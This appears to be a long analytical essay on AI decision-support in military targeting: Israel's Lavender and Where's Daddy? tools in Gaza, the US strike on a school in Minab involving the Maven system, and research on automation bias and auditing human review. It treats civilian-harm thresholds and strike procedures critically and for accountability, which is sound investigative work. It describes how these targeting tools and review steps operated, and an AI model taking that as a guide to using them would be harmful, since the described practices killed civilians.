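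For some buildings, the most important rule defined what could count as a target. The army had a category of "power targets", which included residential towers, banks and universities. Several sources said the army hit them to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. The army still wanted some military link, but one floor connected to Hamas could qualify a whole tower. "I understood that the floor is an excuse," said a source who had taken part in earlier operations, adding that this was what he had been told.

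The source described a deliberate pretext, but was anonymous and talking about earlier wars. The air force's chief of staff told reporters that every attack of this kind in the new war had a legitimate military target. By the military's figures, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were power targets. If one floor is enough to justify an attack, better software will only find more floors that qualify.

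Where's Daddy? follows people whom the army has already marked. According to the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, it tracked thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home, which the officer then marked for bombing. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm any other technical details. The IDF does not mention Where's Daddy? in its account of the other two tools.

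Checking whether a listed phone has reached a listed address doesn't require a trained model. The important choices were which phones and addresses to list. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord" because the pace of attacks had slowed. The officers also said the army chose to strike men at home because they were easiest to find there, although there was no military activity in those homes. The military responds that Hamas hides its fighters and weapons among civilians, and the same officers partly agreed.

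### A voice, a phone and a number of deaths

The officers said that once Lavender had marked someone as a junior militant, staff had to check only that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice on the line suggested the software had made a mistake. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

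Checking for a woman's voice is a sensible way to catch one kind of mistake, but it can't catch a man whom the model has wrongly marked. In the invented example, where everyone is male, all 9,500 non-members on the shorter list would pass the check. The drone program reportedly treated being a man of a certain age as evidence of being a combatant. This check reused half of that rule, the part about being male, at the step where a person was supposed to correct the machine.

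The 20 seconds are one officer's estimate of his own work, not an average from a log. Elliott notes that the military has not explicitly denied the figure, though it insists that an analyst must independently verify every target. The estimate and the requirement could both be real if staff ignored the written procedure. A review that short might result from what RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* would call tiredness, hurry or too much trust in the software, and experiments on automation bias can help to separate those causes.

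The army could have reviewed the names more carefully. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours. At half an hour each, they take 18,500 hours, or about 23 eight-hour days for 100 analysts. Half an hour may still be too little to establish that someone is a militant, but the length of the review depended on how many people the army assigned to it and how long it was willing to wait. Another intelligence source defended the short check to +972 Magazine by saying that a junior militant did not justify the manpower and time.

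The tools identified a person by his phone twice, when Lavender scored his communications and when Where's Daddy? located him. B. said the most common mistake occurred when a militant gave his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". The new owner could then be given the militant's score, pass the voice check and carry the phone home to his family. According to Human Rights Watch, neither cell towers nor GPS data alone can locate a phone precisely enough for such a strike. The sources said houses were sometimes bombed when the target was not inside, because officers had not checked again beforehand.

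The last crude rule was a limit on how many civilians a strike could kill. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. It sometimes allowed more than 100 for a senior commander. The American general Peter Gersten has said that in the war against ISIS the usual limit for a low-level commander was zero, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15.

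B. said the Israeli limit fell from 15 to five after a week, which made it "really difficult for us to attack" when a whole family was at home. He said his superiors then raised it again. With the same model and the same man on the list, a house with ten other people in it was a permitted target under the limit of 15 but not under the limit of five.

Suppose the army bombs 1,000 houses, each containing a man on the list and ten civilians, and everyone inside dies. If every listed man is a militant, 10,000 civilians die. If 10% of them are not, 10,100 civilians die. Perfecting the model would therefore reduce civilian deaths by about 1%, while a limit of five civilian deaths per strike would prevent all the strikes. The model's errors still matter, because the 1,100 people in the 100 houses without a militant die for no military gain.

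Applying the limit also requires knowing how many people are at home. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what looked like operational data in the source code of the military's evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. The data included population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the data, but the data resembled what reporters had described as part of a system for estimating civilian harm.

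The IDF says its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for every strike, and do not allow strikes by category. But the officers described a fixed limit for a whole category of people. They disagree on some details. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while others said the army approved Lavender's list about two weeks into the war and kept expanding its use for weeks afterwards. They may have served in different units, but an investigator would need dated orders to combine their accounts into a single timeline.

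### Machine, policy or analyst

In September 2026 a documentary called *NAZA*, based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, opened at the Venice film festival. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) put "AI Picks Who Dies" in its headline. The directors, Abraham and Szor, instead write in *‘NAZA’* (2026) that the film is about orders and policies, and that the killing of civilians was premeditated. One officer told them he had cleared hundreds of strikes knowing that families were at home, and explained, "You understand that the objective is to destroy."

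Abraham had also written the Lavender investigation, which attributed thousands of deaths to "the AI program's decisions". That wording overstates the program's role in choices that the same article traces to people. According to the article, the army first decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as an assassination target, whatever his rank, and turned to automation because that list was too long to compile by hand.

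In a 2024 analysis published by RUSI, a British defense think tank, Noah Sylvia also concludes that any failures of accuracy or discrimination must be blamed "solely on human choices". Sylvia warns, however, that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the military's systems.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave Israel's leaders the means to do what they already intended. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. When he was told that the army did not have that many approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly said, "I don't care about targets," and demanded that it bring down buildings. In Ben Daniel's view, AI made up the shortfall in targets and also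 made mass bombing look like thousands of separate decisions, each of which a lawyer could defend.

The first half of that argument is persuasive for junior militants, because the army could not have produced tens of thousands of names in weeks by building a case against each man, as it had before. It explains less about the first days of the war, when half the targets were power targets. The army was already under pressure to find more targets then, before it approved Lavender's list for automatic use and the tool helped to meet that demand.

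The software may also have changed how officers felt about the work. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." People set the threshold, the voice check and the limit on civilian deaths, so this case differs from the "responsibility gap" that philosophers worry about, in which nobody answers for what a learning machine does.

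Defenders of the military say that critics overlook what happens after the software makes a suggestion. According to Elliott, the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan describe the tools as a very preliminary step. More senior intelligence officers and legal advisers then examine the suggestions in a "target room", and Mimran says that they sometimes send suggestions back. Some defenders accept the AI label and the idea that such tools were bound to come. *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* (Neustein, 2026), an opinion piece for Israel National News, calls Lavender AI-driven and "inevitable".

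Elliott doubts that the later checks were thorough. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any one time. If they had reviewed every target, each lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied under the article that lawyers need not review every file, that commanders can apply the law themselves, and that anonymous sources deserve much more caution.

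Cox is right that the number of lawyers can't show whether analysts did their jobs. Elliott's figures come from the days before the reported approval of Lavender's list, so they are evidence of general haste but only weak evidence about the 20-second check. His explanation of the dispute is still plausible. He suggests that the military is describing how the process should work, while the officers are describing how people used the tools under pressure.

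Lawyers have since examined the officers' account. In June 2026 the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a paper on Lavender and the laws of war. In an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), they explain why they think using Lavender leads to systematic violations. Everyone in Gaza gets a score, so everyone who scores above whatever threshold the army sets becomes a target. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, a legal analysis published at West Point, the US military academy, also describes an erosion of civilian protection.

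The laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, and a resemblance to known militants is weak evidence against that presumption. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that states are starting to accept probabilities as substitutes for legal assessment. The military's best reply is that analysts use a score only to decide where to look. That would be a good answer if analysts did look, so the legal argument depends on the disputed 20 seconds. Rehak says much of what is known about Lavender's data comes from journalists, so the paper's conclusion is only as strong as the officers' testimony.

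A UN commission has described Israel's conduct in Gaza as genocide, which Israel denies. That finding concerns what people intended, so it would not depend on whether Lavender was a model or a database.

The military insists that an analyst identifies each target, an authorized intelligence officer approves it, and a commander decides whether to strike. It has not tried to excuse itself by saying that AI chose the targets. If its account is true, an investigator with legal powers can ask for those people's names, the threshold and civilian limit in force on the day of the strike, and the times someone opened and approved the file. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* reports that the organization sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no reply.

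## Tracing the decision to strike the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's military, and American files still listed its building as part of that base. Unlike the men on Lavender's list, a school stays in one place and anybody can look it up, but no later step in the targeting process stopped the strike.

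To trace the decision to strike the school, an investigator can follow the building's target entry from the database to the launch. At each step, she asks which facts are public, who supplied them, and what someone could have done to prevent the strike. She has to be especially careful with the sources, because much of the public account comes from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters while a Pentagon investigation was still open.

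### How many people died

Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, has named at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. In April the prosecutor of Minab county announced a final toll of 156, down from 168. His count includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old fetus.

Higher figures still circulate. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), an NPR report from March, gives at least 165 dead. A CNN story carried by KEYT quotes Iranian state media as reporting 168 children and 14 adults killed. The 168 may be an earlier total for all the dead that was later reported as children only. Boys used the ground floor of the school, though many reports call it a girls' school, and the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among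 the dead pupils.

### An old entry and a stray note

American databases had listed the compound as a military site for years, while the school had become visibly separate from it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), in a story from The Washington Post, dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, describes a 2018 satellite image showing brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. Torpey's article summarizes a Bloomberg investigation of 18 September, which relied on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. The school was on Google Maps, and Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* shows that it was easy to find on the web.

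The military's main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times, but no one updated its entry.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the military used seven-year-old imagery. If so, the pictures date from about 2019, a year after the soccer pitch appeared in the commercial image, so their age can't be the whole explanation. Either nobody looked at them closely or they showed less than the commercial ones.

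Correcting the entry would have prevented the strike. Military experts interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said the building would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school.

In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the target database. Bloomberg first reported this in late June 2026. At least one other intelligence database was not connected either, according to the Los Angeles Times report.

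It is less clear what the analyst wrote. The Decoder's headline describes "a note saying one was a school", but its article mentions only changes. If the note mentioned only new walls, it would have justified another look but not proved that children were inside. Connecting the two systems would have shown the note to the people building the target list. An email from the analyst to whoever maintained the entry would have done the same, as long as that person acted on it.

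### The warnings about old intelligence

In July CNN reported that the military had known about the wider problem. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The officials did so for "expediency", although the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had built-in alerts. The sources believed this contributed directly to the strike.

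The New Arab describes these warnings as being about out-of-date intelligence on Iranian targets in general. Someone who didn't know about the school could have acted on them by ordering a fresh check of every old entry before it went on the list for the first day.

That would have taken time, but perhaps not much. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If, hypothetically, 600 of them had old entries and comparing each with a recent image took half an hour, the work would take 300 hours, or one 7.5-hour day for 40 analysts. If the analysts weren't available, commanders could have left the unchecked sites for later.

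### What Maven did with the entry

The site then went into the Maven Smart System, the software that American staff use to assemble targets and plan strikes. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* traces it to a 2017 program for analyzing drone and reconnaissance images automatically. The company Palantir built the present system, and more than 100,000 military personnel and officials use it, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The system combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven's AI scans imagery first and flags objects for analysts to examine. Maven can also suggest targets, rank them and help staff choose weapons.

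Officials told Bloomberg that Maven received the old entry for the building in Minab along with other candidates and recommended it as a target for the first day. They did not explain, at least in Torpey's summary, how it made that recommendation. It could have used a written rule that put every IRGC naval site first, a score from a fitted model, or a language model's reading of the file. Any of these could have led Maven to recommend the school, because each would have started from an entry marked as military.

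Claude, Anthropic's language model, was available inside Maven, but accounts of its role differ. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarizing documents. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites the use of Claude through Maven by Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, as a sign that AI is now central to American warfighting.

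All of this concerns the campaign as a whole. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what part Claude had played in the school strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). When a model runs inside a military customer's system, the company that made the model may never see what staff ask it. An investigator would therefore have to ask Central Command for any prompts and answers that mention the Minab site.

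Officials cited by Bloomberg said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why. This is hard to reconcile with CNN's report of built-in alerts. If those alerts were in Maven, staff were warned about old records and proceeded anyway. If they were in a different program, staff who worked in Maven may have taken the absence of a warning there as a good sign. The alert logs should settle this by showing which alerts appeared for this entry, on whose screen, and who dismissed them.

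A simple written rule at this link could have stopped the strike by withholding any recommendation based on an old entry until someone had checked it against a recent image. Palantir has since added more ambitious checks. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it, and have already caught some anomalies. So such a check was technically possible, though it might not have caught this error.

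Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality. This is a fair answer to the charge that Maven malfunctioned, but it doesn't explain why staff believed Maven would do a job that Palantir says it was never responsible for. An investigator should look for the answer in the user manual and the training slides.

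### The last checks before launch

According to Albergotti's sources, when the military chooses a fixed target in advance, its lawyers can normally scrutinize the target list, and reviewers check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If the reviewers notice an anomaly, they can ask for image-recognition software to compare satellite pictures taken at different times. Nobody Albergotti spoke to could say whether anyone had asked for that comparison at Minab. If nobody did, the military failed to use an AI tool that might have saved the school.

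An optional step called target vetting tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether the review included vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Someone who searched for the site on Google Maps at this stage could have stopped the strike.

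The Pentagon also had teams whose job was to prevent civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that their staff had fallen by roughly 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20 people across the department, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

At ten minutes per target, enough to look at a map and a recent photograph, reviewing 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours. Ten people could do it in two long days, while one person working eight hours a day would need three weeks. The full team may never have looked at every target, so we can't be sure it would have reached the school. But one person could not have looked at them all in the time available.

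Under American doctrine, a military commander makes the final decision to strike and has to distinguish military sites from civilian ones. President Donald Trump ordered the campaign, and his administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault. Torpey's summary of the Bloomberg investigation does not name the officer who approved this target.

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States "directed the strikes at the building of the school". It found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and had acted recklessly. The finding is about the state's conduct and doesn't settle whether any particular officer is liable, for instance under the rules on command responsibility.

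A commander could still have stopped the strike by leaving the site off the first day's list until someone had checked it. Surprise is a real military reason for hitting many targets at once, but a weak one for hitting an unverified building that would still be there the next day. Even a short delay would have saved lives. The school had announced it was closing because of the war and was calling parents to collect their children. Many parents told interviewers that the first missile came 30 minutes or less after they heard about the closure.

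### How the explanation changed

In March, Trump told reporters that Iran had hit the school with one of its own inaccurate weapons. This first explanation did not involve software. By mid-March, a preliminary American assessment had found the US at fault, according to Michigan Public. Associated Press (2026) later reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit.

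Critics meanwhile suspected AI, and Claude was an obvious candidate because news outlets had reported that the military used it in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon. AI Productivity's *Pentagon Investigates Whether AI Targeting Error Led to Iran School Bombing* reports that on 6 March the news site This Week in Worcester cited findings that an AI program had flagged the school's position from archived data. The later reporting supports part of this, since the data were old and Maven did recommend the site, but people had put the building on the target list long before.

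On 18 March Albergotti reported in Semafor that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite pictures, rather than AI. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a web search could have found the school, and that the early speculation about AI had "turned out to be wrong". That was a strong conclusion to reach before investigators had finished. The New York Times had reported a week earlier that they were examining whether AI was to blame.

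In his Guardian essay *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, Kevin Baker also attributed the strike to the database, which the Defense Intelligence Agency had not updated when the building became a school. He gave the software a larger role than Semafor's headline did, noting that the whole operation's targeting ran on Maven. heise online reported a similar view, that the cause was old data passing through a very fast process with too little human review, and that no language model was responsible.

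In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, published in April, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) compares the strike with two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people in 2015 and another that killed ten civilians in 2021. The comparison is a useful check on blaming AI for the strike, because the US military was making deadly targeting mistakes years before this war.

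The reports of the analyst's note in June and the ignored warnings in July fitted this view well. Bloomberg's September account confirmed the bad intelligence and the old imagery, but the officials who described the internal review added a third failure, overreliance on Maven.

"Humans, not AI" is therefore too simple an explanation. If staff relied on Maven to catch stale records, as they would not have relied on a paper list, then having Maven changed how carefully they checked, which fits the definition of automation bias. Maven also cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, which helped commanders attempt 1,000 targets in a day and left less time to confirm each one. Former officials made a similar point in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). They said the systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, but the people using them may have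 been unable to keep up.

But saying that people relied too much on Maven is different from saying that Claude chose the school. An investigator can separate the two claims by asking what would have happened if one link in the chain had been different and the rest the same. If someone had corrected the entry in 2019, Maven would have had no military site to recommend there, and the school would probably have survived. If Maven had not existed, the wrong entry would still have been on the list. Staff with more time might have caught it, or they might have struck the school anyway, as their predecessors struck the wrong people in Afghanistan. So there is much better evidence that the wrong entry was necessary for the strike than that Maven was.

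The evidence for overreliance is also secondhand, from unnamed officials. Officials at a headquarters that failed to check its targets may find it easier to talk about misplaced trust in software than about that failure. Their account is plausible and specific enough to test. An investigator could compare how long staff spent on each target before and after they began using Maven, and ask the people who handled this entry what they thought Maven had checked.

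### Headlines and incident trackers

Researchers and policymakers who count AI failures often rely on public trackers, which turn news stories into standard entries. OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), an entry dated 14 April, reports in an AI-generated summary that Maven produced over 1,000 strike options on the first day and that using its recommendations resulted in civilian casualties, "including a school bombing". The entry justifies its classification on the grounds that the system directly contributed to a lethal strike. The page carries a notice that the information does not represent the OECD's official views.

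The entry shows how an inference can come to be stated as fact. Maven helped plan the campaign and the campaign hit a school, so the summary presents the strike on the school as a result of Maven's recommendations. In September, officials cited by Bloomberg did say that Maven had recommended the site, but the tracker had made the connection five months earlier. The summary also leaves out the database, so a reader would conclude that the fault began with the AI.

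Sources also use the number 1,000 for different things. Torpey and O'Connor use it for the targets that US forces hit on the first day, while the OECD's summary uses it for the options that Maven generated. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, which would give the language model a much larger role than The New York Times described. These could be separate counts that happen to be similar, or writers may have turned a count of strikes into a count of suggestions, first by Maven and then by Claude. Before citing any of these figures, an investigator should find the original statement and check what was counted.

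A tracker could limit the damage by recording who identified the system's role, on what evidence, and when someone last checked. A March entry for this strike might have read "Claude: suspected by critics, no evidence published", and an editor could have revised it in September to "Maven: recommended the site, according to unnamed officials".

Some headlines put more blame on AI than the articles under them did. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts alongside AI, and reports that the Pentagon declined to comment. O'Connor's headline describes AI as betraying Trump's war, but former officials in the article mostly blame people.

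Critics and the press applied the AI label to this strike, and there is no sign that the Pentagon tried to use AI as an excuse. Officials had readily credited Maven with the campaign's speed, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets. But officials were silent about the school. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site. By late September the Pentagon had not answered publicly, citing the continuing investigation.

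### The unreleased report

The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command has held it since, according to a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent. An official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed further examination. That could be true, given how long the entry had been wrong, but the delay also left the report with the command whose decisions it examines.

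On 13 July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters). In September officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon had still not released it by 20 September, and a spokesperson said only that the incident remained under investigation.

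## Checking whether human reviewers used their judgment

The officials who said that staff had relied too much on Maven offered no measurements. Psychologists have measured this tendency in experiments since the 1990s, and an auditor can use their methods to check an agency's claim that a person, not the computer, made the decision.

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it (an error of omission). Errors of omission are harder to find afterwards, because a log of overruled recommendations has no entry for cases where the system gave no warning.

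### The flight simulator experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known experiment on both errors. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes how 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the map and gauges never did.

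Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, though the map or gauges would have shown them the mistake.

On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so a belief that it was infallible doesn't explain their errors. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the map and gauges tended to make more errors of both kinds.

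Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the results should "set off alarm bells" about modern cockpits. Yet students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of the 100 compared with 84 for those without it. The aid was right far more often than it was wrong, so its help outweighed the errors it introduced. So an auditor who finds automation bias in an office has not shown that the office would do better without its software.

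A second experiment, with 144 students, tested some common remedies. Some students worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction, and some heard in training that they must verify each one. None of these measures significantly reduced either kind of error. Students who had automation bias explained to them beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions, on average 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

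The participants were students with little at stake, and watching gauges is not much like reading a benefit file. But Skitka reports that a parallel NASA study found the same problem in two-person crews of pilots. An agency that cites a second signature or a reminder on the screen has not shown that anyone checked.

### General deference and selective adherence

In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for two ways people may respond to a computer's advice. People may defer to computers in general and follow the advice whatever it says. They may also follow it when it fits a stereotype and otherwise use their own judgment, which researchers call selective adherence.

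Participants had to make a decision about a teacher's job, and they saw a prediction of the teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The first group was no more likely than the second to follow the prediction.

In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

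The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible but hard to check without comparable data from officials before the scandal. The evidence for selective adherence in these experiments therefore comes from members of the public and should not be cited as a finding about officials.

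In a European Commission (2025) experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were just as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their review did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions, though their own biases still affected the results. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. The Commission concluded that staff need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

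An overall override rate can hide selective adherence. Suppose a system recommends fraud checks on 100 claimants with Dutch names and 100 with foreign names, all with equally strong files. A reviewer cancels 30 of the checks in the first group and 10 in the second. She has overridden 20% of the recommendations, which looks like active review, but claimants with foreign names get 90 checks and the others get 70. To see this, an auditor would have to count overrides separately for each group and compare similar files. Staff at DUO, the Dutch student grants agency, likewise selected students more unequally than the risk score alone would have.

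### Whether knowing about AI helps

Agencies often promise to train reviewers in AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) examined how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it in a security task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After most answers, participants saw a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Whether the suggestion was right or wrong was random.

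People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after about 20% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people become overconfident about what AI can do when they know a little about it, and recognize its limits as they learn more.

These figures count every change of answer, including from wrong to right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers on the five practice pictures, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice. Better evidence for the theory comes from the people who did badly on the practice pictures. When the AI's suggestion could have helped or hurt them, those with little background in AI used it correctly about half the time, while those with the most background did so nearly 70% of the time.

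In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier pictures, where a careful person could see the right answer. The cadets changed their answers to match wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey group.

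Those percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right, so they understate how often wrong advice changed people's answers. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated that about 8% of cadets' answers and 18% of the public's changed to match it. An auditor likewise needs to count only cases where the recommendation was wrong, because only those give a reviewer the chance to catch an error.

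The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The number of trials roughly matches the total number of easy pictures with AI advice, so the "rejections" seem to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

The cadets knew more about AI and had training in military decisions, but they were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice pictures right compared with 52% for the public. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores and AI background. AI background by itself did not predict who followed wrong advice, although the analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall and would have missed a curve like the one in the earlier study. The results give some hope that training in the job itself would help, and less that a general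 course on AI would. They do not cover errors of omission, because participants always saw a suggestion before they could correct an answer.

### What an override rate can prove

Agencies often report how many recommendations their staff override. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations to grant or refuse a benefit, and 1,000 of them are wrong. If reviewers override 50 recommendations, or 0.5%, they correct at most 5% of the errors, and at least 950 wrong recommendations take effect.

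The same 50 overrides would mean something different if the system made fewer mistakes.

| True error rate | Wrong recommendations | Most that 50 overrides can correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 100% |
| 2% | 200 | 25% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 5% |

A low override rate isn't evidence that reviewers used their judgment, or that they didn't, unless the system's error rate is known. Careful reviewers would rarely override a very good system, but careless reviewers might also rarely override a bad one.

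Overrides can also add errors. For a yes-or-no decision, let *e* be the system's error rate, *o* the override rate and *p* the share of overrides that are right. The error rate after review is

*e* − *op* + *o*(1 − *p*) = *e* + *o*(1 − 2*p*)

Review reduces errors only if *p*, the share of overrides that are right, is more than one half. In the example, the error rate falls from 10% to 9.5% if every override is right, but rises to 10.3% if only one in five is.

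A high override rate doesn't prove good review. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. The judges clearly didn't follow the tool automatically, but the figure doesn't show whether their decisions were better than its advice in the other 30% of cases.

To estimate the error rate, an auditor can draw a random sample of cases and have experienced staff decide them again from the files, without seeing the recommendation or the original outcome. If they find 40 wrong recommendations in 400 cases, the error rate is about 10%, give or take three percentage points. The sample should include cases that the system did not flag, or the audit will miss the ones it should have flagged. Michigan's unemployment agency found out how many of its fraud findings it had to reverse only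 by reopening the files.

### What the records show about a review

Most case-management software records when a reviewer opened a file and when she approved the result. An auditor can compare that interval with the time it takes to read the file. The 20 seconds that an Israeli officer said he spent on each target would be too short to read a page of evidence carefully. A long interval doesn't prove that the reviewer read the file, because she may have left it open while doing something else. The auditor can also check which documents she opened and whether she took longer over the cases she overrode.

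A short review does not prove automation bias, because the case may have been easy or the reviewer may have had no time to do better. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on how pathologists use AI, notes that studies disagree about whether time pressure makes the bias worse. If an agency allows three minutes for a file that takes 15 minutes to read, the auditor should report that limit and name whoever set it, whether or not the reviewer showed automation bias.

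The auditor should also ask for a copy of the screen as the reviewer saw it. A reviewer who sees only a score of 8 can't tell that it depends on someone else's criminal record. She also needs to know the system's limits, such as how old its data are. In experiments, people used an algorithm's advice better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing it. These preliminary decisions also give the auditor a useful record. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a way to measure errors of commission by counting cases in which someone first judged correctly, then reversed the judgment after wrong advice.

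Explanations of how an algorithm works have had mixed results. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, cites an experiment in which a simple explanation helped more people recognize that an algorithm was biased. Other experiments have found that explanations make people trust wrong recommendations more. These results may be compatible, since people can recognize that a system is biased without being able to tell which of its recommendations are wrong.

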